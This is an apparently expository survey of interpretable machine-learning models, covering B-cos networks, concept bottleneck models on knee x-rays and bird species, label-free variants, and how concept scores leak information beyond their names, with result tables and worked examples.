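B-cos networks drop learned concepts and return to raw features. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, note that one can already write an ordinary network as input-dependent coefficients times the input, plus a remainder that is hard to assign to any feature. Their design removes the remainder and changes the basic calculation in each layer:

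output = (*w*·*x*) × |cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B* − 1)

Here *w* is a weight vector of length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input matches *w*. With *B* = 1.5, a cosine of 0.81 keeps 90% of the ordinary output, while a cosine of 0.04 keeps 20%. This pushes the network to learn weights that match patterns useful for the task, so the coefficients should be not only exact but also more meaningful.

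In BERT, this change lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on IMDB film reviews. On IMDB, the network's own explanations scored 75.3 for comprehensiveness. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by deleting words and observing the output, scored 70.1, the highest of the other methods Wang and colleagues applied to the same network. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extended the design to graphs, where its explanations matched known patterns in synthetic and chemical data better than GSAT's did, with a small loss in accuracy. The coefficient for each word or atom can still depend on the entire input, so a reader learns how much "sturdy" contributed but not why it received that coefficient.

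## Concept bottleneck models for knee x-rays and bird species

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts, unlike a self-explaining network, which learns concepts without names. People choose the concepts and label them in the training data, and the model learns to score each one before making a prediction. Researchers had built face and animal recognisers this way by 2009, but black-box networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020 to see whether concept models built with modern networks could match that accuracy.

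### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model's decision for an input *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For a knee x-ray, the explainer *g* scores *k* concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the gap between the bones, and the predictor *f* computes the severity of arthritis from these scores. One can turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to *k* units and penalising wrong concept scores in that layer. The images need concept labels only during training.

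Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. Below, *c* stands for the true concept labels, *y* for the true answer, and "error" for the training loss.

- **Independent:** *g* minimises the error of *g*(*x*) against *c*, and *f* minimises the error of *f*(*c*) against *y*. During training, *f* receives only true labels, never *g*'s predictions.
- **Sequential:** *g* trains in the same way and then stays fixed, while *f* minimises the error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) against *y*. It can therefore adapt to *g*'s typical mistakes.
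- **Joint:** both train together to minimise (error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) against *y*) + λ × (error of *g*(*x*) against *c*).

The weight λ determines how heavily training penalizes errors in the concept scores. Suppose that raising a bone-spur score 0.3 above its true value would lower the squared error of the grade by 0.05. The concept's own squared error would rise by 0.09. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.04, so training would discourage the change. With λ = 0.01, the total loss would fall by about 0.049, so training would make the bone-spur score less accurate to improve the grade. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a black box, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds, the values that gave the best decisions while keeping concept accuracy high.

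### Ten clinical findings and 112 bird attributes

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. The data contain 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. The task is to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard 0-to-4 scale of severity. The ten concepts cover bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and sclerosis (hardened bone) in different parts of the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rarer findings, such as cysts.

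Radiologists had recorded most of these findings only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers set the missing findings to zero. The concepts then couldn't separate grade 0 from grade 1, so the researchers merged those two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowd worker had marked whether each of 312 attributes, such as a red wing, was present. The answers were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown. So Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. Every photograph of a species in the training data therefore has the same labels, even if the bird's wings are out of view.

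### Why the bottleneck cost accuracy only on birds

The x-ray column gives the root-mean-square error on the 0–3 scale, and the bird column gives the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Black box that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 0.162 |

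Radiologists use these same findings to assign the x-ray grade, so a model that scores them well has most of what it needs. With the extra training information from the concept labels, the sequential model matched the black box using about a quarter of the data. The last row of the table suggests that these labels account for more of the improvement than the bottleneck itself. A black box that also learned from them reached 0.425, most of the way from the original black box's 0.441 to the bottleneck model's 0.418. The zeros for unrecorded findings probably helped as well, because they were assigned to people with low grades.

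Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which everything is linear. Let *d* be the number of input features, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With enough training data, the independent model's excess error, meaning its error beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most this fraction of the black box's:

((*k*/*d*) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features, answer noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the fraction is 0.11/1.1, or 10%. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 50%. The knee images may not meet the low-noise condition, because two radiologists graded each x-ray but only one recorded most of the findings.

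On birds, the independent and sequential models got about 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or nearly four per photograph, which can be enough to confuse two similar species. Joint training closed most of the accuracy gap because it can adjust the concept scores to separate species better, though this risks leakage. The joint model's error rate was still 3.7 percentage points higher than that of the black box given the same concept labels.

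The bird concepts are also less visual than their names suggest. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels agree with the original labels for each photograph only about 82% of the time. When they trained classifiers on only the per-photograph labels, without the images, the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 76 to 80% for Koh and colleagues' models. A network can reach that higher accuracy by recognising the species from any cue and then predicting its usual attributes, including those the photograph doesn't show. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because the workers who labelled the photographs made mistakes and yes-or-no labels discard detail that an image model could use. But a low concept error on this dataset mainly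 shows that a model's predictions match the typical attributes of each species.

The bottleneck can also improve accuracy when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one type of scene during training and a different one at test time. The black box misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

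More recent x-ray work suggests that a bottleneck preserves accuracy only when the concept scores are good. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) graded 8,260 knee x-rays from 50 measurements of the same three kinds of finding. A classifier that received only the measurements was right 54.0% of the time, while a network that also received the image was right 66.4% of the time. The measurements-only classifier used decision trees, so the missing image may not explain the whole gap. Some of the measurements were also poor. The sclerosis detector was only slightly better than chance, as was the bone-spur grader at one of its four sites. Specialists had labelled the findings in only 400 to 500 images. The task was also harder than Koh and colleagues' version because it kept grades 0 and 1 apart, and even the network with the image recognised only 42% of grade-1 knees.

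### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model scores a knee 3 for joint-space narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, and computes the grade like this (the numbers are invented, and Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for this step):

grade = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.2 × bone spurs = 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8

This rounds to 3, the most severe grade. A radiologist sees on the x-ray that the knee was tilted and judges the narrowing to be only 1. She replaces that score and leaves the other unchanged. The grade becomes 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1. The correction also helps explain the original grade, because it shows that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had scored the joint space as only slightly narrow.

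The radiologist has changed only the model's estimate of the narrowing. The new grade is the one the model gives a knee with less narrowing, and it doesn't predict what would happen if surgery widened the gap. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case in which swelling often accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Marking a knee as swollen can then improve the model's prediction, even though making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis. Corrections can therefore work as long as the concept is a good sign of the answer, even if it isn't a cause.

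To measure the benefit of correction, the researchers simulated an expert by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels. They started with the findings whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but had the lowest error once all ten were corrected. Its *f* had trained on true labels, like those used as corrections, whereas the *f* of the sequential and joint models had adapted to *g*'s imperfect scores.

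The benefit of correction shrank or disappeared in two variations. With λ = 0.01 on the x-rays, the joint model's scores matched the true findings less well, and replacing those scores with the true labels slightly increased the error. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network *f* with a linear layer, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

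On birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour settled all the wing-colour attributes. They chose the groups at random, and the error didn't fall much until they had made several corrections. The independent model again gained most. In the sequential and joint models, *f* receives unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so "yes" has no obvious value, and the researchers entered a score near the top of the training range. A joint model built on probabilities responded better to corrections, but without them it misclassified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model built on scores. All these bird results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and took its answers from the species-level labels.

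Real people make fewer corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two sparrow species apart. Each person judged ten items. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items. The table shows people's accuracy.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
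|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Neither version with concepts was significantly better overall than the verdict alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, just significantly better than with the verdict alone, but accuracy on emails did not improve. The people who made corrections may have been more motivated. They may also have found plumage easier to judge than whether an email applies "time pressure". On sparrows, participants were more likely to change wrong concepts (33%) than right ones (5%), but they left most of the model's mistakes in place.

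### Paying for concept labels

The original bird annotations amount to about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Koh and colleagues argue that concept labels can still be worth collecting in medicine, where adding a new patient may require an invasive procedure, but a doctor already looking at an x-ray can note a few more findings with little extra effort. For most tasks, though, nobody has collected concept labels.

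*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with two existing models. The researchers asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name. They then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score every remaining concept against every training image. A new layer on top of an ordinary image network learned to reproduce these scores, and the researchers dropped concepts whose scores it could not reproduce well. The last layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of the concept scores. About 25 to 35 concepts count towards each class.

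| Dataset | Black box | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 76.1% | 72.0% |

Concepts from a language model can even raise accuracy when there are few training examples. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes a similar method, LaBo, in which GPT-3 writes whole sentences about each class. With one training image per class, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than a linear classifier that used the image features directly. With more images, their accuracy was comparable.

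### Accurate decisions from the wrong concepts

High accuracy doesn't show that a label-free model uses its concepts as named. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out a flaw in the arithmetic of several such models, including the one by Oikarinen and colleagues. If *z* is the list of image features, the concept scores are *W*₁*z* and the decision scores are *W*₂*W*₁*z*, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights. The product *W*₂*W*₁ is also a single table of weights, so with enough concepts, the second step can undo the first and classify straight from the image features, whatever the concepts are called.

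Tapli and colleagues tested this by using random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts. The linear model still got more than 85% right on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. When they added a non-linear step before the concept scores, switching from relevant concepts to random ones lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The choice of concepts therefore matters in the non-linear model, although this doesn't prove that each score measures the concept it is named after.

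Machine-made labels can also be wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human labels for the same concepts. On birds, when CLIP marked an attribute as present, it was right 53% of the time on average. Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects in a picture, was right 97% of the time. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, Grounding DINO was right only 18% of the time, perhaps because such pictures were rare in its training data.

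A few human labels can repair much of the damage. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) labelled concepts for 340 training images, then used a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate the remaining labels from similar images. The method also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, which they used to choose the concepts for people to label next. The table shows F1 scores on birds, where all models used the same 112 attributes.

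| Model | Photographs with concept labels | Species | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | all | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 7% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues | none | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Bottleneck with labels from Grounding DINO | none | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process with CLIP features | 7% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian process with DINOv3 features | 7% | 0.88 | 0.89 |

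The label-free model identified species almost as well as the fully labelled one, but its concept scores were far less accurate, so its explanations would often list wrong attributes even when it identified the species correctly. Stronger image features account for much of the high species scores in the last two rows, so those scores don't show that 340 labelled photographs are better than thousands.

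### The accuracy gap in 2026

How much accuracy a label-free bottleneck loses now depends mostly on the models it uses. With ResNet-50, an older image network, Tapli and colleagues' bottleneck reached 85.5% on ImageNet-100, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. On Places365, it reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3%. Replacing only the model that scores the concepts raised the bottleneck's ImageNet-100 accuracy to 90.1%. With a stronger image network as well, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the linear classifier 96.6%.

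In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck without using a language model to propose concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image model's internal numbers into thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They added these patterns to the bottleneck one at a time, each time choosing the one that best accounted for the remaining differences from a black-box classifier. On six image datasets, the bottleneck matched the black box, beat it or came within about two percentage points of it, using an average of 145 concepts. An automated system can name the patterns only after they are selected, and Stammer and colleagues advise people to check the names. They also warn that the bottleneck will reproduce any misleading shortcut the black box relies on.

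## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

A person reads a concept score as a yes or a no, but the predictor receives the exact number, which can carry information beyond the named concept. This is called leakage, and it can occur even when a model is highly accurate on both its concepts and its decisions.

### Two scores that both mean "present"

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a predictor given only the true concept label would be right half the time. With joint training, the explainer can learn to give crows a score of 0.9 and ravens 0.6, and the predictor can learn to answer "crow" when the score is above 0.75. Every decision is then correct, and every concept prediction is too, since both scores are above 0.5 and count as "present".

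When the concept weight is low, the training loss barely penalizes this code. At the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used on birds, scoring a raven at 0.6 instead of 0.9 would add only 0.004 to the usual training loss, while guessing between two species would add 0.69.

The code also makes a correct intervention harmful. If someone sees the raven's black wings and raises the score from 0.6 to 1, the model changes its answer from "raven" to "crow".

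### High accuracy from irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied explanation methods for already trained networks to the concept scores and found that the scores corresponded to nothing meaningful in the input. A model can therefore score a concept accurately without relying on the part of the image that the concept describes. They suspected that joint training was the cause, because it rewards any score that helps with the answer, and suggested training the explainer without reference to the task.

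*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this precaution is not enough. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false, and a predictor using the true labels could only guess. When the researchers trained the explainer on the concepts alone, froze it, and then trained a predictor on its scores, the predictor was right 69% of the time.

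A score depends on how far an image lies from the explainer's boundary between "yes" and "no", so images for which the correct answer is "no" still get slightly different scores. Those differences followed the direction in which the digit images vary most, with correlations of −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". An image's position along that direction is enough to tell whether its digit is odd or even 86% of the time. Even meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, leaked information in this way, and using more of them increased the leakage.

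A score that predicts well is therefore poor evidence that its concept matters. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for "increased tremors". The score may predict the disease well even if tremors and the disease are not strongly related in the data.

In another experiment, they left out a concept that the task required. Three independent numbers were each positive or negative, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only two of the numbers. When those two disagree, the label depends on the third, so the best possible predictor using the true concept labels reaches an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance.) The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the missing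 number with an AUC of about 0.75.

Adding a spare, unnamed score for the missing concept did not reliably help. In some runs the score didn't capture that concept, and sometimes it picked up information about the named concepts instead. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated scores can still carry information about each other.

### Measuring the two kinds of leakage

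Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

Here H(B) is the uncertainty about B, and H(B | A) is what remains once A is known. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Let *c* be a true concept label, *ĉ* the model's score for it and *y* the answer. Task leakage means that the score is more informative about the answer than the true label is:

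I(*ĉ*; *y*) > I(*c*; *y*)

Interconcept leakage means that the score for one concept is more informative about another concept than the true labels justify:

I(*ĉ*₁; *c*₂) > I(*c*₁; *c*₂)

The crow-and-raven code is task leakage because the score for "black wings" gives 1 bit about the species, while the true label gives 0 bits. If the score also rose whenever the bird had a hooked bill, by more than any real association between the two traits would explain, that would be interconcept leakage.

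Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these comparisons into two measures that run from 0 to 1. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) for one concept is:

CTL = max(0, [I(*ĉ*; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*)] / H(*y*))

Interconcept leakage (ICL) for a pair of concepts uses the model's scores for both:

ICL = max(0, I(*ĉ*₁; *ĉ*₂) / √(H(*ĉ*₁)H(*ĉ*₂)) − I(*c*₁; *c*₂) / √(H(*c*₁)H(*c*₂)))

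With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the code has a CTL of (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with concept weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01. Both models got all their concepts and answers right. They then replaced every concept score with its true label. The model with the larger weight matched the accuracy of a predictor trained on true labels, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The range was −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores.

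They also found that four things increased leakage: a low concept weight, scores that were unbounded numbers instead of probabilities, missing concepts (in 14 of 15 comparisons), and a predictor too simple for the task (in seven of nine comparisons). A linear predictor can't represent "yes only if exactly one of the two is present", for example, so training encodes that combination in the concept scores. This is a problem because people often choose linear predictors for their readability. Raising the concept weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and models with very high weights learned the task poorly.

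CTL examines one score at a time, so it can miss a code spread over several scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together and estimate:

I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

This is the information the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows every true label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had proposed the same quantity. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true labels and another on the labels plus the scores, then compare their prediction losses. On artificial data, the estimate mostly fell as they reduced the planted leakage. Some estimates were negative, though the real quantity cannot be, so small values are unreliable.

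A low leakage score can also be meaningless. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and only 0.002 for an "energy-based" design. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so encoding extra information in the concepts would not improve its answers.

### Penalising everything except the concept

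*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires "black wings" to be recoverable from its score, but doesn't require the score to contain *only* that. In principle, a single score with enough decimal places could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss. Limiting the model to 112 scores therefore limits how many numbers reach the predictor, but not what those numbers contain.

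The proposed remedy penalizes I(Z; X | C), where Z is the score, X the image and C the true concept label. This is the information the score gives about the image once the label is known. If it is zero, all images with black wings have the same distribution of scores, whatever the species.

For a yes-or-no concept, the model uses an unbounded score with a target of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The penalty grows with the squared distance from the target, and a weight γ sets its strength. A crow scored at 4 and a raven at 2 would both be pulled towards 3. Training also adds random noise to each score, which makes small differences useless for encoding extra information.

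To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much the scores revealed about those attributes beyond what the true concepts revealed. The leakage columns give this as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the withheld attributes. The last column is for a model whose predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strongest penalty | Accuracy, yes-or-no |
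|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, object shape | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D, object shape | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| AwA2, animal classes | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |

In the first two rows, the concepts hardly help to identify the shape, yet the standard models identified it almost perfectly, so nearly all their accuracy came from leakage. These models also kept information that was no use for the task. On Shapes3D, for example, they kept enough to reduce the uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%. The penalty removed that information entirely.

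The results are much weaker on photographs. The strongest penalty barely changed the leakage on CIFAR-10, and the drop on birds is about as large as the variation between runs. The leakage measure covers only the withheld attributes, so it misses some leakage. With the weakest penalty, leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. Since the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, the scores must have carried information about the shape itself.

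Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point, so the penalty did not work by making the concepts much less accurate. Correcting concepts helped models with a weak or medium penalty most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. In standard models, correcting many concepts could increase the error. On the animal photographs, which had little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded about equally well to corrections.

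Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise task leakage directly in models that read an image and a text together. Their penalty uses an estimate of mutual information, which is usually made by sorting scores into bins. Binning gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they place a small bell curve around each score instead, which makes the estimate change smoothly with the scores. Their predictor also learns a curve for each concept, instead of the single weight a linear predictor would use.

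One of their concepts for news articles was "athletic performance". Early in training, its scores were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also separated articles about food, music and technology from one another. Late in training, the scores for those three topics had nearly merged. On this dataset, the penalty reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The learned curves halved the concept error and reduced leakage in a different way, which is consistent with Parisini and colleagues' finding about predictors that are too simple.

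The low leakage scores are partly expected, since the penalty targets the same quantity that the test measures. Interventions give more independent evidence, and only this one of the four models compared kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. However, other AI models supplied the "true" concept values by measuring how similar each article was to each concept's name. If those values already contain hints about the topic, the penalty counts them as part of the concept.

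### Yes-or-no scores and incomplete concept lists

Rounding removes the crow-and-raven code because 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez applied this in models whose predictor receives only "hard" yes-or-no scores instead of "soft" probabilities. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models when they trained the two stages independently.

Rounding makes each score much less informative, but several hard scores together can still encode information that their names don't describe. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

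The loss of accuracy depends on whether the concept list is complete, meaning that the true concepts contain all the information about the answer that the image does. Parisini and colleagues trained predictors on true concept labels, which shows how well a hard model could do if it never got a concept wrong. With all the concepts, the predictors identified every bird species. With a significant fraction of the concepts removed, accuracy fell to 83.6% on birds and from 99.9% to 84.0% on skin lesions.

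Havasi and colleagues also tried adding a side channel, a path that carries unnamed information from the image to the predictor. This can recover accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that it harms both interpretability and the usefulness of corrections. The side channel also removes the exclusion guarantee.

### The case for harmless leakage

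*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because concept lists are normally incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the missing information reaches the predictor another way.

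Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that a task is not suitable for a concept-based model when nobody can supply the missing concepts. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If the tumour-grade score also encodes that information, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

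Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is that leakage can be benign if the model keeps it in the right place. Divide the model's internal description into the parts that a person overwrites when correcting concepts and a remainder *R*. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainder contains whatever the image reveals about the answer that the true concepts don't.
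- **Localisation:** the part that a correction overwrites is about as informative about the answer, given everything else in the description, as the true concept is, given the other true concepts.

To encourage sufficiency, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error after every concept has been set to its true value. This term rewards the model for storing information the concepts lack where those corrections won't erase it.

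Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model used the endpoint objective and had 500 unnamed numbers alongside its concept scores. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed numbers, and its concept scores were about as good. Corrections raised its accuracy further. For each species, he also listed the five inputs that each model's predictor weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, but only 2.0 without the endpoint objective.

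These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing as a defence of the explanation. The leaky model's advantage of 26 percentage points depends on information that a reader of the 22 concept scores can't see. The overlap in the top five weights doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either, because hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. That is a reasonable case for using a leaky model, provided that nobody presents the concept list as the whole reason for its answers.

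Good responses to corrections are also weaker evidence than they seem. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network, with no bottleneck or concept loss, on the endpoint objective while overwriting 22 of its internal numbers with concept labels. The network learned to respond to corrections but otherwise remained opaque.

Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in concept embedding models, which describe each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction tells the predictor which list to use. Some of these models, which were given corrections during training, stored more information about the answer in whichever list was correct for the image. Choosing the correct list then helps partly because of this extra information. The named concepts may also matter little in these models, since removing up to 90% of them from training on birds left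 accuracy essentially unchanged.

### Correct interventions that make predictions worse

Espinosa Zarlenga later joined some of Parisini's co-authors to test his two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). They define intervention harm as the average loss after a correct intervention minus the average loss before it. They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

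Their counterexample is easier to follow as an invented knee grade. Let *C* be 1 if the joint space has narrowed, and let *U* be 1 if the knee has a cyst, for which there is no concept. Each occurs in half of all knees, independently of the other, and the true grade is:

*Y* = *C* + 3*U*

The model's narrowing score *Ĉ* is 0 or 1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The model also has an unnamed number *Z*, which records the cyst only indirectly. *Z* is 0 when *Ĉ* and *U* are equal and 1 when they differ. The predictor can work out *U* from *Ĉ* and *Z*, so before any correction it always gets the cyst right.

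Now suppose a knee has narrowing but no cyst, and its true grade is 1. The model misses the narrowing, so *Ĉ* is 0. *U* is also 0, so *Z* is 0. A radiologist then corrects the narrowing score to 1, but *Z* stays at 0.

| | Narrowing | *Z* | Cyst, as the predictor infers it | Grade | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 (right) | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 (right) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 4 | 9 |

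In the predictor, *Z* = 0 still means "equal to the narrowing score", so once that score is 1, the predictor infers a cyst that isn't there. The same thing happens whenever a wrong narrowing score is corrected, so correcting all of them raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, with an error rate *p* and a weight *b* on the missing factor, the average rises from *p* to *b*²*p*.

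The conditions miss this because sufficiency is an average over all knees. Someone who knows the true narrowing label can tell from *Z* whether there is a cyst whenever the model's own score was right. *Z* gives the wrong answer only when the score was wrong, and those are the cases that need correction. With an error rate of 1%, *Z* falls short of perfect sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1. Yet if *b* is 10, correcting the errors raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The harm can grow without limit partly because a larger *b* also stretches the range of grades, but rescaling the grades would not change the hundredfold increase in error.

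Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted in his earlier paper that the conditions alone could not guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on the predictor. His endpoint objective would discourage this model, since storing the cyst directly in *Z* would remove the error that remains after correction. But that objective applies only after someone has corrected every concept. People usually correct only a few, and the model may do badly at any point before all of them are corrected.

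Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic objective. During training, the program picks a random set of concepts to correct, then corrects one more and compares the losses:

penalty = max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or changes nothing. The penalty can adjust the predictor and the unnamed numbers but not the concept scores, so the model can't lower the penalty by making those scores less accurate.

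Using artificial data with five named concepts, the researchers checked all 120 orders in which someone could correct the concepts. Without either objective, 84% of the orders were harmful. The endpoint objective made full correction beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic objective reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonic objective was less effective than the endpoint objective at preventing harm from full correction, so the two work best together.

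On birds, they trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction for each. A negative harm value means the corrections helped.

| | Endpoint objective | Endpoint and monotonic objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Average worst harm along an order | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with harm at some point | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy before correction | 78.2% | 78.1% |

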